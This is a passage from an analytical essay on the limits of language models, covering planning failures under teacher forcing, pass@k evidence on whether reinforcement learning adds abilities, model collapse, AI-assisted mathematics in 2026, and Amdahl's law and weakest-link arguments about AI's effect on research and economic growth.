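3. Only the first step requires looking ahead. To learn it from that token alone, the model has to find the whole chain of backward lookups at once, because a chain with one wrong link gives a wrong answer and earns no partial credit. With ten candidate operations at each of five steps, there are 100,000 chains to try.
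4. When the model has to answer by itself, it guesses the first step and follows that path to the end, which is usually the wrong one.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 examples until they got every training example right. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than guessing, with accuracy of about 1/d, where d is the number of paths. The same thing happened with a pretrained model, GPT-2 Large, and with Mamba, which isn't a transformer, so the transformer architecture isn't the cause.

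When the models learned to write the path backward, from the goal to the start, every step was a simple lookup, and even small models trained from scratch solved the task. The training method was still next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so the failure depends on the order in which the model has to write the path. With a chain of thought, the model could write the backward path first and then the answer.

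Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct tokens during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but usually the models couldn't fit the training data. The follow-up *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the method didn't work consistently, but counts its successes as further evidence against teacher forcing.

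The paper's claim that no wrapper around the model could recover a correct plan is too strong. When the researchers gave the models a random first step, the models followed that path correctly almost every time on most of the graphs. Software that tries each of the d possible first steps in turn and checks whether the path ends at the goal would therefore usually find the answer within d attempts. The model's learning failure is real, but a system that includes this software needn't inherit it.

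It is less clear how often the failure occurs in ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels might learn to write contrived resolutions, because the novelist planned the backstory before the conflict but put the conflict first on the page. They say this would be hard to test.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

In reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, a program checks the model's answers. Because the model learns from its own attempts, it may only become more reliable at finding solutions it could already find.

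Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on two sets of mathematics problems that it wasn't trained on.

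| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training can raise a model's average success rate per attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, so the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

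Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. When the researchers read the solutions to the 25 hardest school word problems that the base model got right, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24.

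#### What counts as a new ability

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds the abilities of the trained one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a supporting proof that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model can't produce any correct answer. But a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so this condition is rarely strictly met. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

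The answer therefore depends on how many attempts a model can need and still count as "able to" solve a problem. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random play, which gives every legal game of Go some chance of happening. If any chance counts as ability, its training only made some games more likely, yet it learned to play better than any human. If training makes a solution appear in every second attempt instead of once in a billion, it has given the model a new ability for any practical purpose.

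The choice of k also depends on the rest of the system. With a perfect checker and 256 attempts, the base model in the table solves 69.1% of the Omni-MATH problems, far more than the trained model solves in one attempt. Without a checker, a user can't tell which of the 256 answers is right, so the trained model is much more useful.

#### Longer training and outside help

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve. The smaller model could therefore represent better solutions than it found by itself. They suggested that reinforcement learning explores too little, because most text that departs far from what the base model would write is nonsense and earns no reward. They left open whether much more training would change the result.

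In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tried longer training, with more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following for a model with 1.5 billion weights. The trained model often succeeded on some tasks that the starting model had failed no matter how many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics problems, pass@k fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so the experiment didn't test reinforcement learning on a plain base model.

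Training for that long takes extra care. Developers often penalize the model for drifting from a fixed earlier version of itself. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this penalty eventually outweighs the reward and training stalls, so ProRL periodically replaces the fixed version with a recent one. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose coding score dropped sharply when the researchers simply extended it. They used the same kind of reset to restore progress. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports the complaint that many studies stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has time to find anything new.

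*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the falling curves. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably around 1/8. At that rate, its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost 1. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it no longer finds rare solutions to other problems. In the paper's experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

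They also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning makes essentially no new problems solvable, based on a drop in one model's pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The tracking results weaken that conclusion because they show that the total can fall even when some new problems become solvable.

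But some of the new successes may be luck. If the base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Chen and colleagues' own method, which concentrates training on problems with few or no successes, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30, but changed it by at most 0.4 percentage points on three other benchmarks. They used one training set and models of one size.

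A model can learn from problems it always fails, but not with GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem, so if every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the weights don't change. Chen and colleagues use a different rule, which makes failed attempts less likely even when there is no success to compare them with.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, avoided this problem by using a teacher's worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on the teacher's solutions, and then continued with GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.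 Because the teacher supplied something new, the result doesn't contradict *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which says that reinforcement learning without outside exploration mainly reweights what the model already produces.

The evidence suggests that common training recipes, especially short ones that reward only final answers, limit the trained model. But longer training, a different choice of problems or a few worked solutions can move that limit, so the evidence doesn't establish a ceiling for every model trained with reinforcement learning.

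### How much a reward can teach

When training gets only a pass or a fail for each attempt, each result carries at most one bit of information. If attempts succeed with probability p, the average is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A result tells the model less when it is easy to predict:

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts needed per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
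| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |

Pretraining provides far more information per token than reinforcement learning. If each token of new text provides even one bit, 10,000 tokens provide 10,000 bits. A 10,000-token reinforcement learning attempt with a 1% chance of success provides 0.08 bits, about 120,000 times less. Ord made this comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) and estimated that the move to reinforcement learning cut the information a model can gain per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

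This limits how fast a model learns from rewards, but it doesn't set a ceiling, because the bits from different attempts add up. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games against itself in three days. The results amount to at most 4.9 million bits, or about 600 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. AlphaGo Zero then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It had also learned from the moves its search preferred, so it got more from each game than just who won.

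The rate matters most when attempts are long and successes are rare. If an attempt takes an hour and 1% succeed, a model gets at most one bit for every 12 hours of attempts. If an attempt takes a week, the limit is one bit for every 12 weeks. Running many copies in parallel saves time but not money. If no attempts succeed, the rate falls toward zero as the model makes more attempts of the same kind. Tasks that take people months could therefore be too expensive to learn from final results alone, even though they are not impossible to learn.

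Developers can get more information from each attempt by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time, or by grading parts of the attempt separately. Ten independent pass-or-fail tests on different parts of a program can provide up to ten bits. Worked solutions provide far more, which helps explain why just a few made such a difference in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

### Training on model output

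In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model is trained on text generated by the previous one. They found that in this process, which they call model collapse, rare material disappears first, and after enough generations the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

When models learn from other models' output, topics can be lost by chance alone. If 1% of the texts in a collection are about some topic, a random sample of 100 texts contains none about it 37% of the time. A model trained only on that sample has no examples of the topic to learn from, and neither does any model trained only on its output. Shumailov and colleagues found this kind of degradation when they repeatedly trained a small language model on its predecessor's imitations of Wikipedia articles. The damage was minor when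 they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding the new data to it. In a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could calculate the error exactly. If the first generation's error is E, then after n generations it is nE when each generation replaces the data. When the data accumulate, it is

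E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds about 1.64E. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original in one case and 1.63 times in the other. Their experiments with language models and image models also found that accumulating data prevented collapse.

Accumulation is closer to what developers do, since books and old web pages don't vanish when models write new text. But it only prevents the collapse. For a model to get better by learning from its own output, something has to separate good output from bad. Reinforcement learning does this with a checker, which is why training on a model's own attempts can raise its accuracy. Even then, the falling pass@256 looks somewhat like the early stage of model collapse, in which rare solutions disappear first.

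### Is the whole approach a dead end?

LeCun has called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI. Besides his argument about compounding errors, he says that text contains too little information about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models of 2024 were trained on from text. Much visual data is repetitive, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference. It is also more about the data than the training method, since developers can train a model to predict tokens that represent images or video.

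Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a different reason in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models learn what a person would say, while an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen when it acts. He argued that without a goal, nothing counts as the right thing to do, so the model can't learn from experience.

This objection is strong against a model that has only been pretrained. It is weaker against one that writes programs and learns from whether they pass their tests, because that model is given a goal and learns what its actions do. Patel answered that imitation can provide a starting point for this kind of learning. Sutton could still reply that few activities come with an automatic test, and that this training ends before anyone uses the model.

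#### Learning after training

The weights of most deployed models stay fixed while people use them. A model can use what it reads in a conversation, but it starts the next one with the same weights. Critics conclude that it can't learn anything lasting, unlike a new employee, who does so over several months.

A system with fixed weights can still change its behavior. The controller of a Turing machine is also fixed, but what the machine does depends on what it has written on its tape. Similarly, an agent can keep notes, records of past mistakes and programs it has written, and read them before the next task. This works only if the notes contain what the agent needs and the model consults them. In Mainen's experiment, a model skipped the lookup and answered from its training. Some skills, such as playing the violin, are also hard to put into notes.

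Developers can also change the weights by training the model again, but new training can damage old abilities. Cai and colleagues cite studies in which models that learned a new specialty lost earlier knowledge and reasoning skills when the researchers didn't control the mix of data. Including old material in the new training can reduce this loss, but it adds to the cost.

So the objection is right about a weakness in current systems. An assistant that has to relearn a company's habits every morning is less useful than one that remembers them. But keeping the weights fixed after training is a choice about how to run the system, and next-token prediction doesn't require it.

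### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

*Mean Articulation Machines* argues that language models are unlikely to make scientific breakthroughs because of how they choose tokens. The models give higher probability to tokens that were common in similar training text, and the software that picks each token rarely picks improbable ones. The article concludes that this filters out the rare word combinations that new ideas need.

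This reasoning has the same gap as other arguments from a component to the whole. A text can be new even if every token in it was a likely choice. If a model writes 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the probability of that exact text is 0.9^1000, or about 10^−46, so it has almost certainly never existed before. Most such texts are uninteresting, but a new proof can also consist of familiar steps in an order that nobody has tried.

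In 2026, models produced new mathematics. According to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, in May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about unit distances, the pairs of points in a plane exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the construction and wrote it up. Levent Alpöge later announced a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as his collaborator.

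The same article objects that a language model is built to give the most probable answer and can't guarantee that the answer is true. That is a good reason to check the model's proofs, but not to assume that none of them will be both new and correct.

#### Gowers's assessment

In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist and one of the nine who checked the unit-distance result, calls them "extraordinarily impressive" in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). One of the problems concerns networks in which every pair of points is joined by a line in one of k colors. With enough points, some triangle must have all its sides in one color, and OpenAI proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially with k. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected anyone to solve this problem in his lifetime.

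He noticed that nearly all the most famous results are examples or counterexamples, though models can also prove difficult general statements. He suspects this reflects how models search. They can draw on a great deal of mathematics and work quickly, so they can try many not especially original ideas until one works. Experts often told him they were amazed at first, but found on closer inspection that the approach was not very novel. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) similarly sorts the results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques.

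Gowers thinks people still have a better "nose" for which ideas are worth pursuing, which can matter a lot in a long search. With ten options at each of 12 steps, there are a trillion paths to explore, but someone who can rule out all but two options at each step has only 4,096. In his conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often claimed to have reduced an open problem to a narrower one, but after five such reductions there was still no obvious progress.

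He gives two reasons why training might not teach this skill. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so they rarely show how mathematicians chose their direction. And a model that can run a huge search gains little from being selective. He suggests that developers could penalize models for exploring too many dead ends during training, and he expects models to learn the skill quite soon.

#### Which part deserves the credit?

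We can't tell from the published successes how often models fail. FrontierMath Erdős gives a better idea because it counts results on a fixed list of problems. The run with a fixed budget solved only 2 of the 68 problems, or about 3%. A run with a larger budget might solve more, so this score doesn't measure a ceiling either.

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have not yet verified the collection. Even when a result has a Lean proof, people must still judge whether the formal statement matches the intended problem and whether the result is new or important. The number of manuscripts is therefore weak evidence of how many discoveries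 the model made.

Even the verified results are evidence only against the broadest claim, that a system built on next-token prediction can't discover anything. They can't show which part of the training was responsible, because the models went through both pretraining and reinforcement learning and their developers haven't published the full details. The systems also had large amounts of computation, and people chose the problems and decided which results to announce. A defender of Yue and colleagues could say that the base model would have found the same counterexamples after enough attempts, and the published results don't rule this out.

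To separate these causes, an experiment would have to compare one base model with and without reinforcement learning. Both versions would need the same tools, checker and budget, and they would have to work on problems that nobody had solved when training ended. Gowers proposes a related test using weaker models that have been partly shielded from the mathematical literature, since an idea that looks original may come from a paper the model has read.

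## What do the engineering analogies show?

An engineering analogy supports a conclusion about AI only if it has a rule for how parts combine and AI systems follow the same rule. Two of the analogies in use, the chain with its weakest link and Amdahl's law (a formula from computer design), have such a rule. Economists have begun to test both rules on software and on the whole economy. Comparisons with tree climbers, car engines and aircraft show that something can happen in general, but give little reason to think it happens in AI.

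### The treetop and the moon

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman for defining progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, he wrote, climbing a tree counts as progress toward the moon. AI programs of the time could play checkers and prove simple theorems, but Dreyfus doubted that more work of the same kind would lead to human intelligence.

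The comparison holds only if the method has a ceiling and the goal lies above it. This is true of trees, since the tallest known one is about 116 meters high and the moon is 384,000 kilometers away. But the height reached so far doesn't show whether a method has a low ceiling. To judge that, one has to know how the method works. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fueled rocket rose only about 12 meters in 1926, lower than many trees, but much larger liquid-fueled rockets took people to the moon 43 years later.

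Dreyfus therefore needed a separate reason to think that AI was like climbing. He gave one by also comparing AI researchers with alchemists, who couldn't turn lead into gold because chemical reactions never change one element into another. This is a closure argument, since no series of such reactions can do it either. Dreyfus thought the corresponding property of computers was definiteness. A digital computer handles only discrete, unambiguous data, so he concluded that it can't tolerate ambiguity as people do when they understand a sentence or judge a chess position.

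The linking premise turned out to be false. Each operation in a neural network is exact arithmetic, yet language models on digital computers translate ambiguous sentences well, a task in an area Dreyfus had called "totally intractable". He also expected chess programs to reach a fundamental limit, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Dreyfus was right about the short term, though. Herbert Simon had predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and ten years later nothing close to one existed. Dreyfus also didn't apply his limit to every system that included a computer. He thought a chess player who picked out the promising lines and let a machine calculate them would be a formidable opponent.

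### Engines and aircraft

Notes on a lecture by Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, compare a language model to the engine of a car, which supplies the power but goes nowhere by itself. The analogy is right about the model alone, which does nothing until software runs it. Potts wants people to judge whole systems. His *Selected talks* include a 2024 webinar called "Large Language Models Get the Hype, but Compound Systems Are the Future of AI".

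Engineers can calculate how a better engine affects a car. At high speed, most of the power goes into pushing air aside, and the power needed for that grows with the cube of the speed. Doubling the power therefore raises the top speed by only about 26%, and it doesn't improve the brakes. Nobody has a comparable formula for how a better model affects an AI system. Unlike an engine, a better model can also take over work from the other parts, for example by planning, checking answers or writing its own scaffold. So nobody could have used the analogy to predict how much a harness with more memory would raise GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

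Potts and his coauthors also made the point in a testable form in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab et al., 2024), where they argued that the best AI results increasingly come from systems with several components. Since then, developers have trained models to do some of the work that separate software used to do, such as breaking a problem into steps, so the boundary between the model (the engine) and the rest of the system (the car) keeps moving.

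The aircraft comparison appears in a standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They point out that engineers learned to build flying machines when they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. They think AI researchers should likewise study the principles of intelligence instead of trying to make a machine that passes for a person.

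A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust, while an airplane gets lift from a fixed wing and thrust from a propeller or jet. A wing that can't flap doesn't prevent flight if another part supplies the thrust. The analogy between birds and airplanes therefore refutes the claim that a machine must work like a brain to match what a brain does.

The analogy with airplanes and birds doesn't show that any particular machine will succeed. An inventor whose wings were much too small could also have said that there was no need to copy birds. Engineers can calculate before takeoff whether a wing will hold up a given weight, because its lift is proportional to its area and to the square of the airspeed, but AI researchers have no such equation for intelligence.

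### The chain and its weakest link

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. He notes that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Every link in a hanging chain carries the same load, so the chain breaks when the load exceeds the strength of its weakest link. Strengthening any other link makes no difference. This holds only when the links are in a row. If a second chain hangs beside the first and can hold the load alone, the first can break without the load falling. Von Neumann's voting circuits similarly get reliable results from unreliable parts.

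An AI system resembles a chain when every step of a task has to be right and nothing can correct a mistake, but not when a model can make a hundred attempts and a good verifier needs to find only one that works. Anyone who uses the analogy therefore has to say which arrangement the system has.

Jones also argues that weak links could slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks, since breaking a single link can do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology lab. Its weakness at other tasks would hold back economic growth but wouldn't prevent the attack.

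### Amdahl's law

In many kinds of work, a slow step adds time without setting a hard maximum. The computer architect Gene Amdahl analyzed this case in 1967, when he argued that adding processors to a computer would speed up most programs only so far. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a fraction f of that time goes to work that a new tool does s times as fast. The rest of the job still takes 1 − f, and the faster part now takes f/s. The overall speed-up is

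1/((1 − f) + f/s).

For example, if a tool does nine hours of a ten-hour job fifty times as fast, those nine hours shrink to about 11 minutes, but the tenth hour is unchanged. The whole job then takes about 1 hour 11 minutes, which is about 8.5 times as fast. Even if the tool did its part instantly, the job would still take an hour, so the speed-up can't exceed 10 times.

| Share of the time affected (f) | Ten times as fast | Fifty times as fast | Instant |
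|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

The formula is plain arithmetic, so it can go wrong only through its assumptions. Several of them are doubtful for AI:

- The fraction f is a share of time. If an AI writes 80% of a program's lines, f isn't necessarily 80%, because typing those lines may have taken up only a small part of the programmers' day.
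- The job stays the same. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with a faster computer often take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner.
- The steps follow one another. If one person writes code while another reviews it, the slower of the two sets the pace, as in a chain.
- The other steps take as long as before. Reviewing could take longer because there is more code to read, or less time because AI helps with that too.

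The usual reply to an argument from Amdahl's law is that somebody will speed up the slow step next. They would have good reason to, because in the ten-hour example the untouched hour now makes up 85% of the remaining time. Halving it would raise the overall speed-up from 8.5 to 14.7, while making the fast part instant would raise it only to 10. Anyone who argues that the limit will last should therefore explain why the slow step will stay slow.

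### AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) applies Amdahl's law to the company's own work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. People can't review code that quickly, so human review has become a bottleneck. Staff also have far more project ideas than they can pursue.

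Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold speed-up requires AI to help with at least 75% of the original work.

Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would have done otherwise, as one would expect from Gustafson's point. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years, but that doesn't mean the company got four years closer to its next model.

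Anthropic argues that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions. People would spend most of their time setting direction, a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and Claude would do the rest. But if that fraction stays fixed, the total speed-up has a fixed limit. If setting direction was 5% of the original work, research could become at most 20 times faster, however good Claude becomes at everything else.

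Anthropic thinks the most likely scenario is one in which people still set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. To match 10,000 people, the part left to people can be at most 1% of the original work, and to match 100,000, at most 0.1%. This seems a lot to assume, since those people would also have far more results to judge.

Anthropic also argues that AI will take over the slow steps. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the code. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but not nearly enough to replace human review.

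The evidence on research judgment is mixed. Anthropic had its models suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. A Claude judge that was shown how each session ended preferred the suggestion of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, to the person's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in another 127 cases, where the person's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

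### From code to finished software

Mert Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a whole day. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined how much of that gain reaches the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier, and measured the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

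Adding up the effects of three generations of tools, they found 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), 50% more projects and 30% more releases. They also built a model of why the gains shrink. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and the human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

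(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on input from the previous stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. As σ approaches zero, the stage behaves like a chain, and extra code adds nothing unless people also review more. At σ = ½ the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with f = θ and s = A. At σ = 1 or above, enough extra code can make up for any shortage of human effort, so there is no ceiling.

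Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to data on autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which lies between the chain and Amdahl's law. The middle columns below show the formula's results with these values, first for the increase in code they measured and then for an unlimited amount of code. The last column shows the measured effect of agents that write and edit code while the developer supervises.

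| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Unlimited code, model | Supervised agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +228% | unlimited | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +59% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +32% | +109% |
| Changes submitted for review | +11% | +19% | +20% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +9% | +20% |

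If AI helped only with writing code, even an unlimited supply of code would increase releases by only about 9%. The agents increased them by 20% because they also help people organize and submit their changes. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving toward the later stages, which supports the reply that slow steps don't have to stay slow. But releases still grew far less than lines of code, which increased by 741%.

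The exact values of θ and σ are less reliable than the general pattern. Demirer and colleagues fitted two numbers to five data points, assumed that every stage works the same way, and called the result suggestive. Developers may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. People who started using Docker, a non-AI programming tool, had about 23% more commits in the long run. AI-written code can be wordy, which inflates the number of lines but not the number of releases.

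*Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026) shows a similar gap across developers in general. It estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this raised code contributions by only 3.6%, so AI's share of the code is evidently not a good measure of its share of the work.

#### Apps that nobody uses

Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the agents arrived to about 100,000 in April 2026. But together, each month's new apps still received roughly the same number of ratings in their first three months. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

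Either the additional apps are worse, or people have no attention left for new ones, and we can't tell which from the data. Better AI could improve the apps, but a lack of attention would be harder to fix, since faster programming doesn't give people more time for their phones.

### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti apply the same reasoning to economic growth. They report that in past decades, machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines that improve faster. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, automation accounts for about half of past growth. Jones and Tonetti also simulated three futures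 with AI, and explosive growth took decades in all of them.

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, and in one economic model an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Amdahl's law gives the same answer. If f is the share of the economy that software can speed up without limit, output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is about 1.02 when f is 2%. The calculation assumes that the extra software leaves the other 98% of the economy unchanged. If software could also do the work of accountants, lawyers and engineers, f would be far larger. At f = 50%, the economy could double.

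People who accept the same formula can therefore disagree widely about the future. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the dispute to how seriously each side takes weak links. It cites Jones and Tonetti's figures, which suggest that output might be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100.

In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, enough to double the economy in under six years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30%, enough to double it in under three years, mainly because the blogger expects automation to come much earlier. Jones agrees that growth would accelerate once AI had automated the vast majority of the weak links. A forecast for 2040 therefore depends mostly on a guess about which tasks AI will be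 able to do by then, and Jones and Tonetti call their own numbers preliminary.
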